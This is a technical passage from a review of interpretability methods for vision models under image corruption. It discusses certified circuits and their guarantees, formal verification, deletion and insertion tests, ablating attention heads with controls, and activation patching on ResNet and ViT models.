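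The method guarantees that certified decisions stay the same after up to *r* edits to the set of photographs, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph. With threshold τ and deletion rate *p*, the certified radius is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln 0.55}{\ln 0.6}\right\rfloor=\lfloor 1.17\rfloor=1$$

So the guarantee covers one edit, with 99.9% confidence. A stricter threshold wouldn't extend it to two, because even τ = 1 gives only 1.36, which rounds down to one. To cover two edits at τ = 0.95, the deletion rate would have to be about 0.742, leaving an average of only 13 of the 50 photographs per run.

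The main results are for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The table gives the accuracy of the full model, the best ordinary circuit and the best certified circuit, with the share of channels in each circuit in brackets.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 (70%) | 0.92 (42%) |
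| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 classes | 0.81 | 0.93 (70%) | 0.98 (42%) |

The ImageNet-C row covers only defocus blur at severity 2, one of the benchmark's 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The team tested no other corruption type, so the row provides no evidence about noise or JPEG compression.

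The team found the circuits using all 50 validation images of each class. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C from the same images, so the blurred test images are copies of the photographs used in the search. They are suitable for testing how blur affects a circuit, but they don't show how the circuit performs on new photographs. The clean ImageNet row has the same limitation because the search and the test used the same images.

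### Why high accuracy can be a bad sign

Each circuit in the table is tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "beagle" for every image would therefore score 1.00 as a beagle circuit. If every class had a circuit like this, the average would be 1.00 in every row, even though no circuit could distinguish its class from the others.

A less extreme bias also raises the score. In this invented example, the beagle circuit leaves out channels that support "basset".

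| Blurred photograph | Full model: beagle, basset | Beagle circuit: beagle, basset |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 4.0, 4.5 | 4.0, 2.0 |
| Basset | 3.0, 5.0 | 3.0, 2.2 |

The full model classifies both dogs as bassets and the circuit classifies both as beagles, so each gets one of the two photographs right. Testing only the beagle photograph would make removing the evidence for bassets look like an improvement, because the circuit gets that photograph right and the full model gets it wrong.

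The ImageNet-O result suggests that something like this happens in the real circuits. Those photographs show objects that belong to none of the model's 1,000 classes, so the class counted as correct is not in the picture. The certified circuits still output that class 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the full model. A bias towards the circuit's own class explains this more easily than better recognition does.

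A circuit that is much more accurate than its model also can't be a faithful copy of it. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right on 94% of images and the full model on 7%, so they must disagree on at least 87%. In every row, the difference between the two accuracies is the minimum rate of disagreement.

| Test images | Ordinary circuit agrees on at most | Certified circuit agrees on at most |
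|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 95% | 83% |
| ImageNet-C (blur) | 85% | 65% |
| ImageNet-A | 47% | 13% |
| OOD-CV | 47% | 27% |
| ImageNet-O | 88% | 83% |

These limits mean that a circuit's higher accuracy here doesn't show that it is more faithful. If blur reduces the model's accuracy to 57%, a circuit that explains the model should usually fail on the photographs the model gets wrong. The limits don't prove that ordinary circuits are more faithful, though, because actual agreement could be much lower for either kind of circuit.

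Anani and colleagues instead argue that abstaining removes unstable components, like the bird neuron in the crocodile circuit, and leaves the concept itself. In their pictures for "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the excluded channels respond to hands and wrists. Certified circuits also did clearly better than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so averaging over many runs doesn't explain the whole gain.

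Their rediscovery test supports the same conclusion. They rediscovered the circuits on each of the other datasets, and the certified circuits generally had a higher IoU with the originals than ordinary ones did. The exception was ImageNet-O, where results varied widely for both. Certified circuits are usually smaller, so chance overlap is unlikely to explain their higher IoU. This is decent evidence that certification selects a more consistent set of channels.

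But consistency doesn't rule out bias, because the channels selected in nearly every run may be those that favour the class most reliably. The paper attributes the fall in accuracy in large circuits to "competing or spurious features", but the full model may need a competing feature to recognise a basset. Running every circuit on images of the other classes would help to settle this by showing how often the beagle circuit mistakes them for beagles.

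The way circuit size was chosen also makes the transfer result look better. For each dataset, the table reports the size that gave the highest accuracy on that dataset. The best certified circuits kept 34% of the channels on clean images but 42% on blurred ones. A user with only the clean results would have chosen 34%, and might have got less than 0.92 on blurred images. A proper transfer test would choose the size on clean images and use the same size on corrupted ones.

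Measuring agreement with the model avoids much of this trouble. Vi-CD comes closer to doing so by using only photographs that the full model classifies correctly, for which accuracy and agreement are the same. A bias towards the circuit's own class could still go unnoticed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a more demanding test on language models, checking whether a circuit's margin between possible answers predicts the original model's mistakes. Two kinds of circuit with equal numbers of connections scored 0.894 and 0.645, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same test on noisy photographs would show whether a vision circuit fails when its model does.

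### The result for ViT-B/16

Certification made little difference to accuracy on ViT-B/16, the one vision transformer that Anani and colleagues tested. Its best certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points across all five datasets, compared with 20 points for ResNet-101 on blurred images. The transformer's largest gains came on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where the certified circuits were also substantially smaller.

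The paper presents this as confirmation that its method remains effective on transformers. Certification barely reduced accuracy, and smaller circuits are easier to study. But the large improvement on shifted images, which is the main reason to think that certified circuits survive corruption better, was found in ResNets.

The difference may arise because zeroing a channel removes less in ViT-B/16 than in the ResNets. In the ResNets, zeroing a channel at the end of a block removes everything the channel has accumulated up to that point. In ViT-B/16, it removes only what one MLP block adds and leaves all the attention heads and the rest of the residual stream active, so evidence for other classes can still reach the class token. Repeating the experiment with heads or connections also removed could test this explanation.

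### What the guarantees cover

The certificate for one edit covers replacing one clean photograph with a noisy copy, because that counts as one edit however strong the noise. It doesn't cover adding noise to the whole set, since replacing all 50 photographs takes 50 edits.

A larger radius can't solve the problem. With 50 photographs and a threshold of 0.95, covering 50 edits would need a deletion rate of about 0.988, which leaves an average of 0.6 photographs per run. Fifty edits could also replace every beagle with a teapot, and the guarantee would still have to hold, so the certified decisions couldn't depend on the class at all. The radius did reach 59 with good accuracy on ResNet-101, but that experiment used 1,000 photographs per class, so the edits still affected only a small part of the set.

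Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify circuits against changes to the images themselves. They put a copy of the circuit next to the full model and give both the same input. A verifier, which is a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output, then checks whether

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

for every image *z* within a small distance of the example images. Here $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and δ is the permitted difference. Unlike accuracy on a single class, this test counts against a circuit that does better than its model.

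Every certified circuit holds throughout its region by construction. The ordinary circuits used for comparison had passed the same check only on sampled images, and they often failed to hold throughout the region.

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that hold | Ordinary size | Certified size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
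| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Circuit sizes are averages, counted in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the other datasets. Finding an ordinary circuit took less than a second. A few extra components were enough to make a circuit hold throughout the region, which suggests that ordinary searches remove slightly too many components.

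Test results also depend on the values that replace the removed components. Hadad and colleagues found ordinary circuits by setting those components to zero or to their average, then let the values vary over the range that slightly altered images could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits stayed within the permitted difference. Adding noise to Vi-CD's counterfactual inputs also changes the replacement values, so a circuit could fail for that reason even if its connections worked as before.

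None of these certified models is a vision transformer, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Worst-case guarantees are also poorly suited to random noise. A region that limits how far each pixel value may move must allow changes of about 0.36 to cover Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 on a 224×224 image, because the largest of the 150,528 random values is usually that big. That region also includes images with every pixel value moved by 0.36 in the most harmful direction, and hardly any small circuit would match its model on all of those. A guarantee that a circuit matches its model on, say, 99% of noise draws would be more useful, and Hadad and colleagues name statistical guarantees as a direction for future work.

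## Telling a changed model from a failed method

When noise or compression changes an explanation, either the model now computes something else or the method has stopped describing what it computes. The similarity score between the two heatmaps can be equally low in either case. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar keep only pairs in which the original and degraded images get the same top class, but this doesn't separate the two cases. A model could label both images "beagle" while relying on the dog's face in the first and its outline in the second, and the pair would pass the filter.

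### Four cases

| Explanation | Computation | What happened | Mistaken conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The finding still holds | The method is faithful |
| Changed | Unchanged | The method failed | The model now uses something else |
| Unchanged | Changed | The method missed the change | The finding is robust |
| Changed | Changed | The method may have followed the model | The method is unstable |

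A map that stays the same may have been wrong from the start. Guided Backpropagation maps, for example, stayed the same even for a randomised network. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a convolutional network correctly classified three slightly noisy copies of a handwritten 3 with high confidence, but the LIME explanations differed substantially. LIME probably failed here, although the network could have computed something different for each copy and still classified all three with high confidence.

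If compression or noise changes both the model's behavior and the explanation, the method may not have failed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out that a faithful explanation of a sensitive model has to be sensitive too.

Noise alters nearly every activation, so a changed activation isn't enough to show that the model's computation changed in a meaningful way. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes judging the change in an explanation against the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations. That standard may be too lenient for corrupted images. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) studied three models in which a vision transformer feeds a language model that answers questions about the image. Corruption moved the image tokens in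 nearly unrelated directions that together spanned almost the whole activation space. Judged against changes that large, almost any change in a heatmap could seem acceptable, even if most of the changes to the tokens had no effect on the answer.

It is more useful to ask whether the part of the computation identified in the finding still plays the same role. Comparing attention entropies or logit-lens curves, as Gao and colleagues do, can't show this, because a difference inside the model may not affect the prediction. The three checks below intervene on the image or the model instead.

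### Check one: delete the highest-ranked patches

The deletion test removes patches in the order of the heatmap, highest score first, and records the probability of the class after each removal. If $x_\theta$ is the image without its top fraction $\theta$ of patches, the result is the area under the curve:

$$\text{deletion}=\int_0^1 p(c\mid x_\theta)\,d\theta$$

A small area means the probability fell quickly, so the map ranked important patches first. In the insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds patches in the same order, a large area is good.

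Some studies also remove the least important patches first. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes a vision transformer's 196 image patches one at a time in each order, then subtracts the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve. On ImageNet, attention rollout scores 0.474 with the least important patches removed first and 0.205 with the most important removed first, a difference of 0.269. The difference for BiCAM, the paper's own method, is 0.382.

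Every severity needs its own random control. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found that random patch orders did well on insertion tests and badly on deletion tests with vision transformers, because these models cope well with randomly missing patches. A high insertion score may therefore be weak evidence of the map's quality. The control also matters when comparing networks. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), rollout maps of a small transformer were about as stable as the maps of two families of convolutional networks, but their deletion area was less than half as large. Some of that gap may come from how each network reacts to missing pixels, regardless of the map.

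Deletion scores also depend on the starting probability. Suppose that deleting the map's top 20 patches lowers the "beagle" probability from 0.90 to 0.45 on the clean photograph and from 0.50 to 0.25 on the noisy one, while random deletion lowers it by 0.09 and 0.05. The map's advantage over random deletion falls from 0.36 to 0.20, but dividing each figure by its starting probability gives 0.40 for both images. The two kinds of score can also change in opposite directions. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares a vision transformer with pruned versions of it and reports both. In pruned models retrained by distillation, the insertion advantage over random maps rose, while the insertion area divided by confidence fell.

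If the heatmap has changed, swapping the maps helps the tester find out why. The tester deletes patches from the noisy photograph using the clean photograph's map. The numbers in this invented example are the drops in the "beagle" probability after 20 patches are deleted.

| Clean map's patches | Noisy map's patches | Random patches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 | The model still uses the old region, and the heatmap failed |
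| 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 | The model uses a new region, and the heatmap followed |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Both regions matter, and each map shows one of them |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Neither map works, or no 20 patches matter much by themselves |

If the two maps are the same, swapping them has no effect. In that case, a map that beats random deletion on the clean photograph but not on the noisy one probably fails to reflect a change in the model.

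### The objection that deletion makes unfamiliar images

A photograph with black squares in it is unlike the model's training data, so the model's confidence may drop because of the squares rather than what they hide. If noise spoiled the heatmap by making the image too different from the training data, deletion makes it more different still, and the test may fail for the same reason as the explanation. Any 20 black squares might ruin the prediction on a noisy photograph. Deleting the top-ranked patches would then have no more effect than deleting random ones, and the tester would conclude that a correct heatmap was wrong.

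This happens with convolutional networks. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of clean ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50. Its predictions drifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", and were mostly unrelated to the picture once a quarter of it was gone. Deleting the patches that LIME ranked as most important changed the prediction about as often as deleting random ones.

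A vision transformer doesn't need the black squares, because the tester can drop the tokens instead. Removing 20 patches from ViT-B/16 after the position embeddings are added leaves 177 vectors, each still marked with its position. When Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a smaller model, the test began to work. Predictions changed fastest when they removed the patches that the model's own LIME explanations ranked as most important, and next fastest with explanations from a ViT-S trained from another seed. Explanations from the ResNet had little effect, as did random ones. LIME had an advantage here because it finds important patches by removing them. The result therefore shows that the test can distinguish good maps from bad ones, but not that gradient heatmaps would pass it.

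*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) says that discarding tokens avoids the bias altogether, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Jain and colleagues claim only a substantial reduction, and an input of 176 patches is still outside the training distribution of a model trained only on inputs of 196.

Another reply is to retrain the model. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a procedure from 2018, the tester also blacks out pixels in the training images and trains new copies of the model on them, so that blacked-out pixels are no longer unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this, removing a random half of the patches during training. Retraining helped the ResNet a great deal but made almost no difference to the ViT, so they consider it unnecessary for transformers with dropped tokens.

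Retraining also produces a new model, so the result doesn't show what the original relied on. If the retrained model still recognises the beagle without the face, the rest of the photograph contains enough information, but the original model may have relied on the face. Corruption makes this problem worse. The models that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on noise became better at noisy images, so a model retrained on noisy images with holes would have learned to cope with the noise whose effects are being tested.

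In-painting fills the masked area with plausible content. In examples from *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024), heatmaps of masked images highlight the masked areas, which doesn't happen when those areas are in-painted. But *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion, excludes classes that the generator can't draw. The problem is worst for fine-grained classes, so dog breeds could be difficult. The paper also replaces no more than half of the image, because beyond that the generator often adds another object. As with counterfactual inputs, the tester should in-paint before adding the corruption, or the filled area would be the only uncorrupted part of the image.

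A fourth reply keeps the black squares and corrects the score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) multiplies each probability on the deletion curve by a score for how familiar the image looks. If that familiarity score never exceeds 1, unfamiliar images reduce the area under the curve. Because a smaller area counts as better, the correction could favor maps that produce unfamiliar images. Noisy photographs would probably have low familiarity scores even before any deletion, which would make results hard to compare across severities.

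Dropping tokens seems the best choice for ViT-B/16, though nobody appears to have checked whether it is as harmless on noisy photographs as on clean ones. If dropping 20 random tokens as a control does far more harm on noisy photographs than on clean ones, the test is becoming unreliable at that noise level.

### Check two: remove the component at each severity

To test a finding about a head, the tester ablates the head on clean images and on their corrupted copies. Suppose that ablating head 5 in layer 8 lowers accuracy from 80% to 68% on clean photographs and from 60% to 57% on JPEG-compressed copies. The smaller drop on the compressed copies, 3 points instead of 12, does not by itself show that the head lost its role.

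The absolute drop shrank from 12 points to 3, and the relative drop, which is the share of correct answers that depended on the head, shrank from 15% to 5%. The absolute drop can also shrink while the relative drop stays the same. If removing the head had lowered accuracy under JPEG from 60% to 51%, the absolute drop would have been 9 points, smaller than on clean images, but the relative drop would still have been 15%. A tester who reported only the absolute drop would then report a change that may just reflect the model's lower accuracy under JPEG.

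Next, the tester needs to know how much removing other heads in the same layer reduces performance. The three possibilities below are in percentage points and have the same results for head 5.

| Average cost of another head, clean | Same, JPEG | Head 5's excess, clean | Head 5's excess, JPEG | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 3 | Head 5 matters less but still matters |
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 0 | Head 5 is no longer special |
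| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Head 5 was never very special |

An average over the other heads can hide large differences between them, so it is better to show the whole range. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads of a CLIP ViT-B one at a time and found that some removals improved image retrieval, by up to 1.2% in mean recall. Each layer has only 12 heads, so if head 5 were an ordinary head, it would still have the largest effect in its layer about 8% of the time. Circuits also need to be compared with random circuits of the same size, which Żukowska and colleagues report didn't reproduce their circuits' defence against misleading text when steered.

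Sampling error comes on top of this. The ablated and intact models see the same photographs, so what counts is how many answers change. If $b$ of $n$ photographs become wrong after the ablation and $c$ become right, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the tester used 200 photographs. On the clean ones, 30 answers became wrong and 6 became right, a drop of 12 points with a standard error of 2.9. Under JPEG, 14 became wrong and 8 became right, a drop of 3 points with a standard error of 2.3. The 95% interval for the JPEG drop is about −1.6 to 7.6 points, so the head might do nothing on compressed images or might still matter quite a lot. With 2,000 photographs and the same percentages, the interval would be about 1.5 to 4.5 points. The head would then clearly still contribute, and it would be wrong to say it had "lost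 its role" unless other heads contributed as much.

The clean and JPEG sets show the same scenes, so to test whether the drop really shrank, the tester should subtract the JPEG effect from the clean effect for each photograph and use the spread of those differences. Testing many heads also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about 7 of 144 heads that have no effect would appear to matter.

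Even a large, certain difference can mislead, because the two accuracy figures describe different photographs. For example, 12% of the photographs might need head 5 to be classified correctly, and compression might make the model misclassify most of them, leaving 3%. On the 60% that the model gets right both times, ablation then lowers overall accuracy by 3 points with or without JPEG, so the head does the same job on those photographs. On the others, the head or something else may have failed, and accuracy can't show which because the answer is already wrong before ablation. Recording the change in the class score on every photograph gives some information about those too.

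A small effect may also mean that other components carry the same signal. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) removed a head in a chest X-ray model that was suspected of carrying a misleading signal from annotations. Removing it changed 5% of 200 predictions, with no difference between images with and without the signal. Removing two more suspected heads raised that to 10%, again with no difference. The paper concludes that the signal is spread over further components, but the second null result fits just as well with the removed heads never having carried it.

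The unfamiliarity objection also applies to ablation. Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers activations they never normally receive. Using the average output instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). For noisy images, the average can be taken over clean images, which may not fit a noisy run, or over images at each severity, which makes the intervention vary with severity. If the two averages give different answers, the result isn't reliable.

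### Check three: patch clean activations into the corrupted run

In the last check, the tester patches activations from the run on the clean photograph into the run on its noisy copy. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching noisy activations into the clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it.

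Piórczyński and colleagues measure the recovery as

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $M$ is the score of the correct answer minus the average score of the wrong ones. They warn against one trap. Replacing the whole output of a layer always restores the clean result exactly, because the later layers then receive nothing from the noisy image. It is a good test of the code but says nothing about the model.

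Patching layer by layer is therefore informative only when it replaces part of the activations. In ViT-B/16, patching only the class token must give a recovery of 0 before the first layer, where that token is the same for every image, and 1 after the last, where the classifier reads nothing else. Patching only the 196 patch tokens must give 1 before the first layer and 0 after the last. The layers in between show where the damage passes from the patches into the class token. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a transformer that counts shapes. Inserting clean object tokens at layers 6 to 8 raised one prediction from 1 to 2, but from layer 9 on, the prediction was 1 again. The comparison images in that study had fewer objects and no noise.

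Patching also helps interpret the ablation of head 5. Suppose removing the head no longer affects the prediction under JPEG. If inserting the head's clean output repairs much of the prediction, the later layers would still use the signal, but the head has stopped supplying it. If inserting the clean output has no effect either, the later layers may have stopped using the head's output, or other heads may be supplying the same signal.

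Piórczyński and colleagues ran this check under all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, using 100 images for each. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at a time in the vision encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B. Only patching the last MLP in Ovis2 recovered more than about half of the loss. That MLP supplies most of its layer's output, so patching it comes close to replacing everything. The best block to patch depended on the model. In Qwen, it was the first MLP for most blur and digital corruptions. In InternVL, small recoveries were spread across the middle layers, and patching some early blocks made the results worse.

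The damage is also spread out within a layer. Under Gaussian noise, recovering half of the lost accuracy at the final encoder layer required restoring the clean values of about a third of the patches, or 60% of the feature dimensions. Restoring a single head is therefore unlikely to recover much, so a 2% recovery for head 5 means little without the figures for the other heads.

Mixing clean and noisy activations might also create unfamiliar states, but some evidence suggests that it does little harm. When the same team gradually blended each of Qwen's noisy tokens into its clean version, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the clean share, without dipping. That test covered one model, one corruption and 200 images, and it blended every token equally, which is gentler than replacing one block.

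### When only the probe has failed

The same study contains the clearest measured case of a method failing while the information survives. Piórczyński and colleagues trained a linear probe, a small classifier that tests what a model's activations contain, on the average of the image tokens from clean images. The probe had to tell five types of scene apart, such as "open road" and "night drive". Its accuracy was 94.5% on clean images and 57.6% on corrupted ones. On its own, this drop would suggest that corruption had removed much of the scene information.

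They then rescaled each dimension of the corrupted activations to have the same mean and spread as on clean images, and accuracy rose to 84.0% without retraining the probe. Depending on the model, rescaling recovered 71% to 91% of the lost accuracy under JPEG and 75% to 89% under Gaussian noise. Most of the information was therefore still in the corrupted activations, but their mean and spread no longer matched those the probe was trained on. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the team derived the scene types by clustering the same clean activations, but that doesn't explain the recovery.

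A sparse autoencoder trained on clean images might fail in the same way, so it would be worth rescaling its inputs before concluding that a feature has disappeared. However, the rescaled activations show only what information is present, not whether the model uses it. When the team applied the same kind of correction to every token inside the models, the models recovered almost none of their lost accuracy on questions.

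### Which checks have been run

| Check | Vision transformers, clean images | Under JPEG or noise |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Mehri and colleagues, *What Helps—and What Hurts* and others | apparently never at several severities |
| Removing a named head, with controls | a few studies | apparently never |
| Patching clean activations into the corrupted run | not applicable | Piórczyński and colleagues, at one severity, on multimodal models |

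Some studies come close but don't combine all the parts. Kowsar and colleagues measured deletion and sensitivity for the same heatmap methods, but they ran the deletion test on uncorrupted images. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) restores single components after adding Gaussian noise, but it adds the noise to the image tokens rather than the pixels, so the noise doesn't pass through the vision encoder. The noise is also strong enough to reduce accuracy to chance. Piórczyński and colleagues were looking for ways to repair a model, so they didn't test an existing finding about one.

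The missing experiments require little compute. One experiment would take 1,000 photographs at five severities and delete 10, 20 and 40 tokens from each, in the order given by the clean map, the noisy map or a random ranking. That takes 45,000 runs of the model, slightly fewer than one pass over the ImageNet validation set. Removing each of the 144 heads in turn on the same images takes 720,000 runs, or about 14 passes.
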